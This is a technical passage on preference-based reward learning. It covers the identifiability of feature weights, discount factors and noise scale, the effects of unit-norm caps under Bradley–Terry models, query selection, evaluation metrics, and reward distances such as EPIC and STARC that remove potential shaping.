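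These answer counts look small by later standards. In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) estimates that methods based on deep neural networks need at least 500 answers, orders of magnitude more than earlier methods that actively chose their questions. Deep networks have to learn the relevant features, whereas the cart-pole experiment supplied nine in advance.

### Misjudging the user's competence

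The gridworld experiments also tested what happens when the computer assumes the wrong M. The simulated user's true M was 1, 0.5 or 0.25. The computer assumed either that value or a larger one, so it sometimes treated the user as less reliable than they were.

The user's true M affected how fast the agent improved more than the value the computer assumed. The agent learned faster from a reliable user with M = 0.25, even when the computer assumed the user was unreliable (M = 1), than from a user with M = 0.5 for whom it assumed the correct value. But assuming a higher M also caused the user to make more mistakes, because the computer learned less from each answer and its next demonstrations were worse and harder to tell apart. Akrour and colleagues describe this as a cumulative disadvantage, which is most severe at the start, when all the demonstrations are poor.

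Programming by Feedback does not test the opposite error, an M that is too small, which the formula suggests could be worse. If the user picks the worse behaviour when the margin exceeds the assumed M, the answer has probability zero under the true weights. The computer then rules out the true weights, and later correct answers cannot restore them. An M that is too large only slows learning.

### Weights that differ by a constant

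Requiring the weight vector to have length one is meant to leave a single vector for each set of preferences. It fails to do so when the features are the discounted times spent in each state and all behaviours last equally long.

The commuter's journeys show why. Each lasts three steps, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted times for waiting, riding and walking always sum to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Adding a constant c to all three weights therefore adds 2.71c to every journey's utility, so no margin changes. (This is the simplest case of potential shaping, with the same Φ for every state.) Rescaling the new weights to length one then multiplies every margin by the same positive number, so the order of the journeys stays the same.

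| Constant added to (−1, 2, 1) | Waiting | Riding | Walking | Margin of walk over bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | −0.77 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.134 |
| 0 | −0.41 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.016 |

All four weight vectors have length one and order the journeys identically. As c varies, the rescaled weights trace half of a great circle on the sphere, from the point where every weight is −0.58 to the point where every weight is 0.58, excluding both endpoints. Even unlimited comparisons with error-free answers identify only this half-circle, not a single point on it, so the unit-norm rule does not fully determine the weights.

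The gridworld has the same gap. Akrour and colleagues gave the goal a true weight of 1 and halved the weight with each step away from it, down to 1/256 in the opposite corner. Rescaled to length one, these weights are 0.75 at the goal and 0.003 in the far corner. Subtracting the average before rescaling gives 0.77 and −0.13. The two vectors are 34 degrees apart, yet they order all 300-step behaviours identically. A learner that orders these behaviours perfectly could therefore look poor if judged by the angle between its weights and the true ones.

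*Centring* the weights, which means subtracting their average from each one, before rescaling to length one removes the freedom. Adding c to every weight also adds c to their average, so the subtraction cancels it and every vector on the curve leads to the same result. For the commuter, this result is the top row of the table. Requiring only length one is incomplete, but also requiring a sum of zero makes the normalisation harmless, provided that the behaviours are varied enough to reveal everything else about the weights.

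Lee and Oh (2026), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Logit Model with Applications to Best Assortment Identification*, state the general condition for a model that includes Bradley–Terry as a special case. Choices can reveal w only along directions in which the available items' feature vectors differ. If these differences do not span the whole space, we can restrict the weights to their span without changing any prediction. The commuter's three journeys differ in two independent directions, which leaves only the constant free. If the train stopped running, the other two journeys would differ in only one direction, and centring would no longer be enough.

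If the noise size M is known, the choice percentages narrow the curve to two points. With M = 0.25, the commuter picks the walk over the bus 94% of the time under the top row of the table and 62% of the time under the bottom row. The percentages therefore determine the length of the centred part of w. Since w has length one, this also gives the size of the constant part but not its sign. For example, (−0.41, 0.82, 0.41) and (−0.95, 0.27, −0.14) predict the same percentage for every pair of journeys, though walking has a positive weight in one and a negative weight in the other. If M is unknown, the whole curve remains possible.

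This does not lead Programming by Feedback to choose worse behaviour, as long as all behaviours last equally long. The two mirror-image vectors are equally likely under the prior and fit the answers equally well, so their constant parts cancel when the computer averages over the remaining weights. The average weights therefore sum to zero without a constraint. APRIL's weights also sum to zero, but for a different reason. APRIL looked for the shortest w that gave each observed preference a margin of at least 1, with a penalty for exceptions. That w is always a combination of differences between feature vectors, and the entries of each difference sum to zero.

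Because of this gap, a negative weight for a state means only that the user likes it less than the average state. In APRIL, a state that no demonstration has visited gets a weight of zero, so unexplored states count as average. Akrour and colleagues noticed that a single fitted w therefore gives the robot no reason to explore, so they considered all the weights that the user's comparisons had not ruled out.

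### When behaviours differ in length

The constant-sum pattern does not hold across behaviours of different lengths. Suppose the commuter could also walk a shorter route in two steps, with discounted walking time 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Under the weights −1, 2 and 1, its utility is 1.90, below the bus's 2.42. Subtracting 1 from every weight lowers the bus to −0.29 and the short walk to 0, which reverses the preference. If the commuter prefers the bus, the constant added to every weight cannot be below −0.64, and further comparisons between journeys of different lengths narrow the range.

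However, these comparisons fix the constant only because time after arrival has no feature and so counts as zero. If we add a fourth feature for time at work and record every journey for three steps, each journey's features again sum to 2.71 and the constant is undetermined again. We can then learn from the comparisons how much the commuter likes waiting, riding and walking relative to being at work, but not whether being at work is pleasant.

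APRIL avoids unequal sums by using the fraction of time spent in each state instead of the amount. The drawback is that a 20-minute journey and a 60-minute journey that are both half waiting and half riding get identical feature vectors, so no choice of weights can give the shorter one a higher utility.

Using fractions of time instead of amounts could have caused a serious problem in one of APRIL's tests, in which an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill as soon as possible. A run ends at the top, and the features do not include that final state. Akrour and colleagues remark that the target reward would need negative weights on every other state. Negative weights would favour shorter runs if the features were amounts of time, but with fractions, adding a large constant to every weight makes them all positive and leaves every comparison unchanged. Even so, after about 15 comparisons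 APRIL matched a competing method that had received an expert demonstration at the start, presumably because fast runs also pass through different positions and speeds.

### Separating the discount from the weights

So far γ has been given. If the computer assumes the wrong value, the weights can absorb much of the error.

Suppose a person is indifferent between one unit of feature 1 now and one unit of feature 2 ten steps later. Then w₁ = γ¹⁰·w₂. If γ = 0.95, γ¹⁰ is 0.60 and the unit-norm weights are (0.51, 0.86). If γ = 0.90, γ¹⁰ is 0.35 and the weights are (0.33, 0.94). The person could therefore be patient and value feature 2 about 1.7 times as much as feature 1, or be impatient and value it almost three times as much.

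Varying the delay does not distinguish the two people, because both prefer feature 2 if it comes less than ten steps after feature 1, and feature 1 if the delay is longer. More generally, if all the weights are positive, raising γ and the weights to the same positive power preserves the order of any two single events. Error-free comparisons between single events therefore cannot separate γ from w, regardless of the number of comparisons or features. Requiring w to have length one does not solve this, because the new weights can be rescaled to length one without changing any preference between events.

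Two other kinds of comparison do separate them.

| Choice | γ = 0.95, w = (0.51, 0.86) | γ = 0.90, w = (0.33, 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 now, or feature 2 after 5 steps | Feature 2 | Feature 2 |
| Feature 1 now, or feature 2 after 15 steps | Feature 1 | Feature 1 |
| Two units of feature 1 or one of feature 2, both now | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
| Feature 2 during steps 0–9, or during steps 10–49 | Later steps | Earlier steps |

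In the third row, everything happens at the same time, so γ cancels and the ratio of the weights can be inferred from the answers. The last row involves only one feature, whose weight cancels, so the answers can be used to infer γ. With γ = 0.95, the first ten steps have a total discount weight of 8.0 and the next forty have 10.4. With γ = 0.90, the totals are 6.5 and 3.4. A learner can work out γ by moving the boundary between the two blocks until the person is indifferent, which over these 50 steps happens after about 12 steps with γ = 0.95 and about 6.5 with γ = 0.90.

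Economists have used this approach with money. *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility* (Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of someone who is indifferent between an extra $10 a week during weeks 1–30 and the same payment during weeks 31–65. The two periods must have equal total weight, whatever $10 is worth to that person. If the discount factor is constant, it is about 0.995 a week.

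In Attema and colleagues' experiment, 97 students gave usable answers about payments over a year. On average, they considered the first 24.5 weeks worth as much as the remaining 27.5. Both this method and a longer one that measured utility first gave a discount rate of about 35% a year. The shorter method assumes that the value of a payment in one week does not depend on payments in other weeks. One of two tests rejected this assumption on average, although most students came within a week of satisfying it.

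Noisy answers provide another way to find γ. Postponing both options by ten steps multiplies the margin between them by γ¹⁰, which leaves 60% of it if γ = 0.95 and 35% if γ = 0.90. A learner who knows the shape of the noise can recover this factor, even from single events, by comparing answers before and after the delay. This works only if people judge distant events as reliably as near ones.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which also concerns comparisons, treats a reward function and its discount factor as a pair, and counts two pairs as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) concerns observed behaviour instead. It proves that, for a class of control problems with quadratic rewards, observing two agents with the same rewards but different discount rates identifies those rewards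 up to a constant. Varying the timing of the options serves a similar purpose when learning from comparisons.

### Why late differences are hard to learn

Discounting also shrinks the margins between behaviours that diverge late. In a 300-step gridworld demonstration with γ = 0.95, the first 14 steps carry half of the total weight and the last 200 carry 0.6%. Akrour and colleagues advise making demonstrations long enough that any later steps would have negligible weight. But a user who watches all 300 steps may well base their judgement on how the demonstration ends.

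If the features sum to one and the weight vector has unit norm, two behaviours that are identical until step 100 and then stay in different states differ in utility by at most 0.0084. With M = 0.5, the model predicts that the user picks the better one only 54% of the time. It would take about 550 comparisons of this pair for the result to be two standard errors from an even split.

The computer uses the same percentages to interpret answers. If the user cares about the ending and always picks the same behaviour, each answer favours the right weights over their exact opposite by odds of only 1.2 to 1. But when two behaviours differ from the first step and the margin exceeds M, one answer rules out the opposite weights.

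The gridworld would not have exposed this problem, because good and bad behaviours differ there while the discount weights are still large. The goal is four moves from the start and half of all moves fail, so a well-trained agent reaches it in about eight steps and can stay. In a task whose outcome depends on the last few steps, the same γ would discount most of what the user was trying to teach.

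## Learning a robot's reward weights when their length is capped at one

Programming by Feedback handled human error with a noise limit M that the computer fixed in advance. A second line of robot research uses the Bradley–Terry model but leaves out β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Some of these learners also cap the length of the weight vector at one. With β fixed, the cap limits how reliable a person can be under the model, so it is more than a convention.

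*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) began this line of work, using simulated cars. The program generates two trajectories that obey the car's physics, a person picks the better one, and the program updates a probability distribution over the feature weights. It learned faster than methods that did not choose which comparisons to present or did not generate new trajectories for them. Papers in this line call the result a reward function, but it assigns a number to a whole trajectory, so it counts as a utility function here.

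### How an answer cuts the space of weights

Suppose a drive has two features, speed and distance from other cars, and the passenger gives both a positive weight. Drive A is one unit faster than drive B but keeps two units less distance, so the feature difference is ψ = (1, −2) and the margin is w·ψ = w₁ − 2w₂. As in Programming by Feedback, an error-free answer rules out a half-space, which is all the weights on one side of a line or plane through the origin. If the passenger picks A, then w₁ is more than twice w₂. If the passenger then rejects a drive that is one unit faster but four units closer to other cars than the alternative, w₁ is less than four times w₂, so w₁/w₂ must lie between 2 and 4.

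Real passengers make mistakes, so these learners use the Bradley–Terry formula with w·ψ as the margin and β = 1. An answer in favour of A then makes weights that score B above A less probable without ruling them out.

Sadigh and colleagues chose each question to remove as much volume as possible from the space of weights. For two options, this rule gives a question the score 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person picks A, averaged over the weights still plausible. The score is highest, at 0.5, when p is 50%.

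Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that showing the same trajectory twice achieves this highest score. Every weight vector predicts 50% for such a question, so the average is 50%. The average is also 50% when half of the plausible weights predict A with certainty and the other half predict B. That question therefore gets the same score, although its answer would eliminate half of the plausible weights. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because the optimiser tended to stop at other questions before it found the best-scoring one.

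They replaced volume removal with *information gain*, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. The identical trajectories score 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the question that splits the weights cleanly scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The new rule favours questions that the person finds easy but whose answers the program cannot predict. Under this rule, the program would not ask whether a robot arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but under volume removal it might.

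In simulations with 100 random weight vectors, the robot learned faster on all four tasks when it chose questions by information gain. Fifteen people then answered questions about simulated driving and throwing, and twelve about a Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the driving and throwing tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

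Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, found that composing questions one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds per question, depending on the task. Picking ten varied questions at once from a prepared set cut this to about 3 seconds. Ten people answered 150 questions in each of two tasks. The simulated car drove sensibly after about 70 answers, and the throwing robot had learned which basket each person favoured after about 100. The researchers judged both by watching the behaviour, which doesn't show whether the fitted weights predicted each person's error rate.

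### The reason given for the cap

Biyik and colleagues cap the length of w at one because, for any positive c, w and cw give the same true preferences. That is correct for error-free choices, which depend only on the sign of the margin. But the logistic formula depends on its size as well. For a feature difference of (1, 1) and weights in the direction (0.71, 0.71), it predicts:

| Length of w | Margin | Chance of picking the better option | Allowed by the cap |
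|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 67.0% | Yes |
| 1 | 1.41 | 80.4% | Yes |
| 2 | 2.83 | 94.4% | No |
| 4 | 5.66 | 99.7% | No |

The four vectors all give the same option the higher reward, but they predict different rates at which the person will pick it. Length therefore has the same effect as β. Changing the direction of w can't raise the margin above the limit, because the margin is at most the length of w times the length of ψ, which here is √2. The highest rate the model can predict is 80.4%, even for someone who picks the better option every time.

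The cap is never a harmless normalisation, because it never leaves exactly one member in every equivalence class. For error-free choices it is incomplete, since w and w/2 predict the same choices and can both satisfy it. With logistic noise and β fixed at 1, longer weights mean more consistent choices, so the cap is an assumption that excludes people who choose very consistently. If β is unknown, the cap is again incomplete, because halving w and doubling β changes no prediction.

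The cap also makes the learner underestimate how informative questions are. If no pair of trajectories differs by more than √2, no question can have an expected information gain above 0.29 bits, although a reliable person's answer can provide a full bit. Under the stopping rule in the 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues, the robot stops asking once even the best question's cost exceeds its expected information gain. With a cost of 0.3 bits per question, a capped learner would stop before asking anything.

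### Separating direction from consistency

One remedy is to require a length of exactly one and estimate β from the answers. The person in the bottom row of the table then has w = (0.71, 0.71) and β = 4. Fixing β at 1 and removing the cap is equivalent, since the unrestricted vector is β times the unit vector. Either way, every pattern of choice rates corresponds to exactly one pair of values for w and β, as long as the person is not indifferent to everything and the feature differences span the whole space. For a person who never errs, the estimate of β grows without limit, like the score of an item that never loses, so a learner with few answers still needs a prior on β.

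Both halves of the remedy are necessary. Fixing the length at exactly one while keeping β at 1 is stricter than the cap, because it also excludes people who are less consistent than the formula predicts, such as the person in the top row.

*APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a programming library for this kind of learning, lets researchers choose which parameters of the user model to fix and which to learn. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses the formula without a separate β for people's rankings of a robot's gestures and handovers.

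Wilde, Kulić and Smith, in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, avoid the problem in another way. They assume that the user picks the better path with a fixed probability p, however close the two paths are. The length of w then has no effect on any prediction, so the argument that w and cw are interchangeable holds. However, choice rates can no longer be used to estimate the size of a margin. The method still learned well in simulations where users erred more often on close pairs.

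### When a wrong scale tilts the direction

A robot that only needs to choose the best trajectory can ignore the length of w, but a wrong scale may still matter, depending on the comparison questions.

Let s be 1 if the person picks A and −1 if they pick B. The average log-probability that the logistic formula gives to the answers is

½ w·E[sψ] − E[ln(2 cosh(w·ψ/2))],

where E denotes the average over all questions and answers. Suppose the feature differences are rotationally symmetric, meaning that every direction is equally common at each length. The second term then depends only on the length of w. For any given length, the best direction is the one that maximises the first term, which is the direction of E[sψ]. By symmetry, that is the direction of the person's true weights, as long as they pick A more often when the margin is larger. A wrong scale therefore does no harm to the direction.

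Suppose the learner asks only two questions, equally often, with feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 1). A person with weights (4, 1) picks the first option 98.2% of the time on the first question and 73.1% on the second. Without a cap, the fit recovers (4, 1). With the cap, the best fit to unlimited answers is (0.91, 0.42), which predicts 71.2% and 60.4%. The capped fit cannot reach either rate, so it balances the two shortfalls, and the ratio of the weights falls from 4 to about 2.1. The robot would prefer three units of feature 2 to one unit of feature 1, while the person prefers the opposite.

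The distortion can be worse for someone who never errs. If this person also always picks the first option in a third question, with a difference of (1, −3), their answers fit any positive weights where the first is more than three times the second. But the best capped fit is (0.99, −0.13), which puts a negative weight on a feature the person values. It predicts only a 47% chance that they pick the first option in the second question, though they always picked it. The third question has a much larger feature difference than the others, so tilting w towards it improves the overall fit even though the model then favours the wrong option in the second question.

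In the 2024 paper, Biyik and colleagues avoid this failure through an approximation introduced for speed. When they sample plausible weights, they assign a probability of 1 to an answer that agrees with w and e^(−|w·ψ|) to one that contradicts it. Every w that agrees with all the answers then fits equally well, so answers from an error-free person, like the simulated users in that paper, never lead the learner to favour weights that contradict them.

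For people who do make mistakes, the approximation has a different problem. A contradicting answer counts less against a short vector than against a long one in the same direction, so the zero vector always fits at least as well as any other. Collecting the same set of answers a second time squares their probability, which under this formula is the same as doubling the length of w. Once every direction contradicts some answers and the plausible lengths are well below the cap, more answers of the same kind only make the plausible weights shorter, without narrowing the range of directions.

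### Changing the units of a feature

A limit on the length of w also depends on the units of the features. Suppose a robot's features are its distance from people in metres and its speed in metres per second, weighted 0.6 and 0.8. Measuring the distance in centimetres multiplies the first feature by 100, so its weight must fall to 0.006 to keep every margin the same. Rescaled to length one, the weights become (0.0075, 1.00). If β is free to adjust, both versions describe the same person, so requiring length one is still harmless.

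However, a uniform prior over directions represents different beliefs in different units. With distance in metres, it gives an even chance that one metre of distance matters more than one metre per second of speed. If distance is measured in centimetres instead, the prior gives an even chance that one centimetre matters more than that same speed, and therefore a 99.4% chance that one metre does. A learner with few answers can therefore reach different conclusions from the same data, depending on the unit.

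With β fixed at 1, changing the unit of distance also changes how much the cap limits choice rates. For two trajectories that differ by one metre and one metre per second, the highest possible choice rate is 80.4% with distance in metres and practically 100% with distance in centimetres. But someone who cares only about speed is still limited to 73.1%, so the new unit relaxes the limit for some people and not for others.

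In the 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues scaled each feature to have variance one when the robot acts at random. This removes the arbitrary choice between metres and centimetres, but it makes the prior depend on what random actions do. A feature that random actions rarely affect gets a small unit, so the prior treats small changes in it as important.

This scaling also implies how often a person errs. If the features are roughly normal and uncorrelated, a person with weights of length one picks the better of two random trajectories only about 72% of the time. Bıyık and colleagues drew their simulated users' true weights from the unit sphere and generated answers with β = 1, so they did not test more reliable users.

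### Scoring the learned weights

Most of this work measures success by the cosine similarity of the true weights and the estimate:

cos = (w_true · w_est)/(‖w_true‖ ‖w_est‖).

This cosine score ignores the length of the weight vectors, so it cannot reveal a misjudged β. It also depends on the features' units. The weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96 when one feature is measured in metres, but the same two preferences have a cosine of 0.99998 when that feature is measured in centimetres.

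Results also depend on whether a researcher averages before or after taking the cosine. The 2024 paper averages the plausible weights first, whereas the 2019 paper computes the cosine for each plausible vector and averages the results. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) prefer the second approach because the first can give a perfect score even when the learner is still very uncertain. With two features, for example, one well-aimed cut leaves half a circle of plausible weights. If their average points exactly at the true weights, the first method gives 1 and the second gives 0.64.

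Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Do we use the Right Measure?*. Their example is a robot that steers like a car and has to trade off a short path against a smooth one. The user weights the two goals equally, at (0.5, 0.5), and two estimates of these weights are equally far from the true values.

| Estimate | Cosine | Loss on the way to the first goal | Loss on the way to the second goal |
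|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The loss is how much less the user values the robot's path than the best available one, whose utility is −5.84 for the first goal and −3.39 for the second. Both estimates have the same cosine, but which one gives the better path depends on the goal. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large for any cosine below 1. The capped fit in the first example above, whose cosine with the true weights is also 0.98, shows why. It reverses a preference, and multiplying both options by a thousand also multiplies the loss by a thousand.

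Conversely, quite different weights can lead to the same behaviour. When Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values. A car that has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right will often take the same path under a wide range of weights.

To see how common the mismatch is, Wilde and Alonso-Mora compared random pairs of weights in three tasks, with different users and scenes. The correlation between the cosine and the value of the resulting behaviour averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. However, even when they measured the value of behaviour directly, a good result in one scene often did not predict a good result in another, so they suggest testing in several scenes.

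Wilde and colleagues also used behaviour to choose the questions. Their program searches for two paths, each optimal under some plausible weights, where taking one when the user wants the other would be the worst mistake. It measures the size of the mistake as a ratio, which depends on where each feature's zero is set, and these zero points cannot be determined from comparisons.

### How many comparisons it takes

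In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) treat prediction and weight recovery as separate goals. They assume that features lie between 0 and 1 and that weights are non-negative and sum to one. They call a learner efficient if the number of answers it needs grows at most polynomially with the number of features and the required accuracy.

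| Questions and answers | Can it predict preferences efficiently? | Can it recover the weights efficiently? |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, no errors | Yes | Not in general |
| Random questions, errors | Only if the questions are varied enough | Yes with Bradley–Terry noise, if the questions cover every direction |
| Chosen questions, no errors | Yes | Yes |
| Chosen questions, errors | Yes, under conditions on the noise | Yes |

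If the answers contain no errors, on the order of (m + ln(1/δ))/ε random questions are enough for the learner to predict new comparisons with an error rate of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, where m is the number of features. But the same answers may not narrow down the weights at all. If one option is better on every feature in every question, all non-negative weights predict the same choice, so the learner predicts perfectly but cannot tell which features matter.

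Errors in a person's answers make prediction harder because the goal is to predict which option they truly prefer, not which one they will pick. If the options in every question are nearly tied, the answers are close to random. For a pair that splits 50.5% to 49.5%, it takes about 40,000 answers to put the majority two standard errors from an even split.

When the learner can choose the questions and the person never errs, the learner can find the weights by binary search. Each question halves the remaining range along one direction, so the number needed is of the order of m·ln(√m/ε), where ε is now the allowed error in the weights. If the person sometimes errs, Ge and colleagues repeat each question and take the majority answer. The number of questions then grows with 1/(F − ½)², where F is the chance of a correct answer when the margin is ε/√(m − 1). For five features, logistic noise and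 ε = 0.1, F is 51.25% and this factor is 6,400.

Noise can help here, as it can with a fixed list of items. When one option is better on every feature, the learner can estimate the margin from how often the person picks that option, and the margin gives some information about the weights. But this works only if the learner knows how large the noise is. Suppose two options differ by (0.5, 0.2) and the weights are (0.3, 0.7), so the margin is 0.29. If the person is twice as consistent as the learner assumes, they pick the better option 64% of the time, and the learner infers a margin of 0.58. Weights that sum to one can produce a margin of at most 0.5 here, so the best fit is (1, 0). The learner concludes that only feature 1 matters, even though the person cares more about feature 2.

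### How recent systems normalise

Several recent systems assume error-free answers, which makes the length of w irrelevant. Mirenzi and Admoni use weights of length exactly one with a uniform prior on the sphere. In their analysis, a question the learner chooses yields at most one bit on average, because the learner doesn't know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the true weights can choose a pair whose answer reveals more. In simulations, an ideally informed teacher needed about 0.8 comparisons per feature to reach an average cosine of 0.8, while a learner that chose its own questions needed about 1.6.

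*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) also describes the weights as a point on the unit sphere, but its method searches a box in which each weight lies between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 if some may be negative, and rescales the result at the end. Searching the box is harmless when the answers contain no errors, because every direction that the signs allow passes through it. For a box of fixed size, the number of questions grows in proportion to n·log(n/ε), where n is the number of features and ε is the tolerance. Each question splits the set of weights still consistent with the earlier answers, so the answers can never contradict each other and the method cannot detect a mistaken one.

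A box is less neutral when a learner treats every point in it as equally likely, as Wilde and colleagues do. The box extends further towards its corners than along its axes, so directions in which all the weights are about equally large are more likely. Diagonal directions are twice as likely as the axes with two features, and 100,000 times as likely with ten.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) compares error-free and Bradley–Terry versions of one system. A language model proposes the features, and the learner has people compare imagined trajectories that differ in at most two of them. The error-free version keeps each weight between −1 and 1, requires every observed preference to have a margin of at least 0.0001, and then rescales the weights so that their absolute values sum to one. Together, the bounds and the minimum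 margin exclude people who make extremely fine distinctions, but the margin is so small that this should rarely matter.

The Bradley–Terry version fits the weights with no cap or penalty, so their length can match the person's consistency. This matters because questions whose two options differ in only one or two features are far from rotationally symmetric, so a wrong length could change the direction of the weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues score the result by how well it ranks 500 real trajectories, which depends neither on the length of the weights nor on the units of the features. With 2,000 noisy answers, the rank correlation with the true ranking was between 0.71 and 0.94 for four objectives in pandemic control and insulin dosing.

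To keep the amount of noise comparable across tasks, they normalise the simulated person instead of the learner, scaling the true utility so that this person picks the better of two real trajectories 90% of the time on average. With features of variance one, and under the same assumptions that gave 72% for weights of length one, this would take weights about 3.7 units long. The person's error rate can be quite different on the imagined pairs used in the learner's queries.

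## Recovering a reward for each step from comparisons of whole trajectories

The robot learners described so far only had to rank whole trajectories. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, usually needs a reward at every step. It searches for the *policy* (a rule that chooses an action in each state) with the highest average return. Many learners therefore assume that a person judges a trajectory by its return, rather than, say, by how far each action falls short of the best one available. They then try to infer the reward for each step from comparisons of trajectories, but many different step rewards produce the same comparisons.

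### Why potential shaping is invisible

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer through either a park or a tunnel. Both routes take two steps, and γ = 0.5. The park route earns 0 and then 4, and the tunnel route earns 1 and then 0. The returns are 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the park and 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 for the tunnel, so the park route's return is higher by 1.

Now suppose the park route earns 1 and then 2 instead. Its return is 1 + 0.5 × 2, which is still 2. A person's answers fit both sets of rewards equally well, however often they compare the two routes.

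The second set is a *potential-shaped* version of the first. Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every step reward. Here the park has potential 2 and the other states have potential 0, so the step into the park gains 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the step out of it loses 2.

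Along any trajectory through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each state in between contributes its potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the trajectory goes on forever, the discount shrinks the last state's term to zero. If the trajectory stops, its final state has potential 0 by definition. Either way, shaping only subtracts the starting state's potential from the return. When all starting states have the same potential, every return shifts by the same amount, so no margin changes.

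The rule about final states matters when trajectories differ in length. If the customer's location had potential 1, a two-step route would gain 0.25 from it and a one-step route 0.5, so comparing the routes could reveal the change. Adding a constant c to every reward amounts to giving every state, including the final one, a potential of −c/(1 − γ). This is why the same constant changed no preferences among the commuter's three-step journeys but reversed one when a two-step walk was included.

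The starting states matter too. If there were a second depot with a different potential, only comparisons between trips from different depots would reveal the difference.

### Why scaling first goes wrong

A learner might scale a whole table of step rewards to length one, as Programming by Feedback does with feature weights. This scaling treats the two equivalent tables differently.

| | Depot to park | Park to customer | Depot to tunnel | Tunnel to customer | Length | Margin after scaling |
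|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| Shaped | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.41 |

Before scaling, both tables have a margin of 1, so with β = 1 they predict that the person picks the park 73.1% of the time. After scaling, the original table predicts 56.0% and the shaped one 60.1%. Shaping changes the length of a table but not its margins, so dividing by the length makes the margins depend on the shaping.

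Other potentials can bring the scaled margin anywhere between 0 and 1.58, which corresponds to choice rates from 50% to 82.9%. With β fixed at 1, requiring length one therefore does not determine a unique table, because many tables of length one give the correct margin of 1. It also assumes that the person's margin is at most 1.58, the largest that a table of length one can give.

Scaling preserves the order of the routes, which is all that error-free answers depend on. But researchers also want to know how close a learned reward is to the true one, and shaping can make equivalent tables look very different. If the park has potential 8, its route earns 4 and then −4, and its discounted return is still 2. The cosine similarity between this table and the original is −0.63, which would suggest nearly opposite preferences.

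### Removing the shaping first

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that deals with shaping before scale. Its first stage replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over random states S and S′ and a random action A. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both the original reward and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any remaining constant.

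The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards, so that their scale doesn't matter, and turns it into the distance √[(1 − ρ)/2]. This distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 for exactly opposite rewards. A distance that can be zero between two different objects is called a *pseudometric*. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes pseudometrics as ideal for recognising equivalent rewards.

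*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) follows the same order but uses the moves that the environment allows. One version of the method starts from any fixed policy and computes V(s), the average return from state s onwards under that policy. It then replaces each reward with the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states s′. The result measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from that state.

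For a robot that tosses a coin at the depot, V at the depot is 1.5 under both tables, but V in the park is 4 under the original table and 2 under the shaped one. The first stage of either method makes the two tables identical.

| | Depot to park | Park to customer | Depot to tunnel | Tunnel to customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both, after EPIC's first stage | 0.09 | 2.84 | 0.59 | −0.16 |
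| Both, after STARC's first stage | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Scaling the last row to length one gives every person who prefers the park the same margin of 1.41. That is fine for EPIC and STARC, which only measure whether two rewards favour the same behaviour, but predicting choice rates still requires a separate β.

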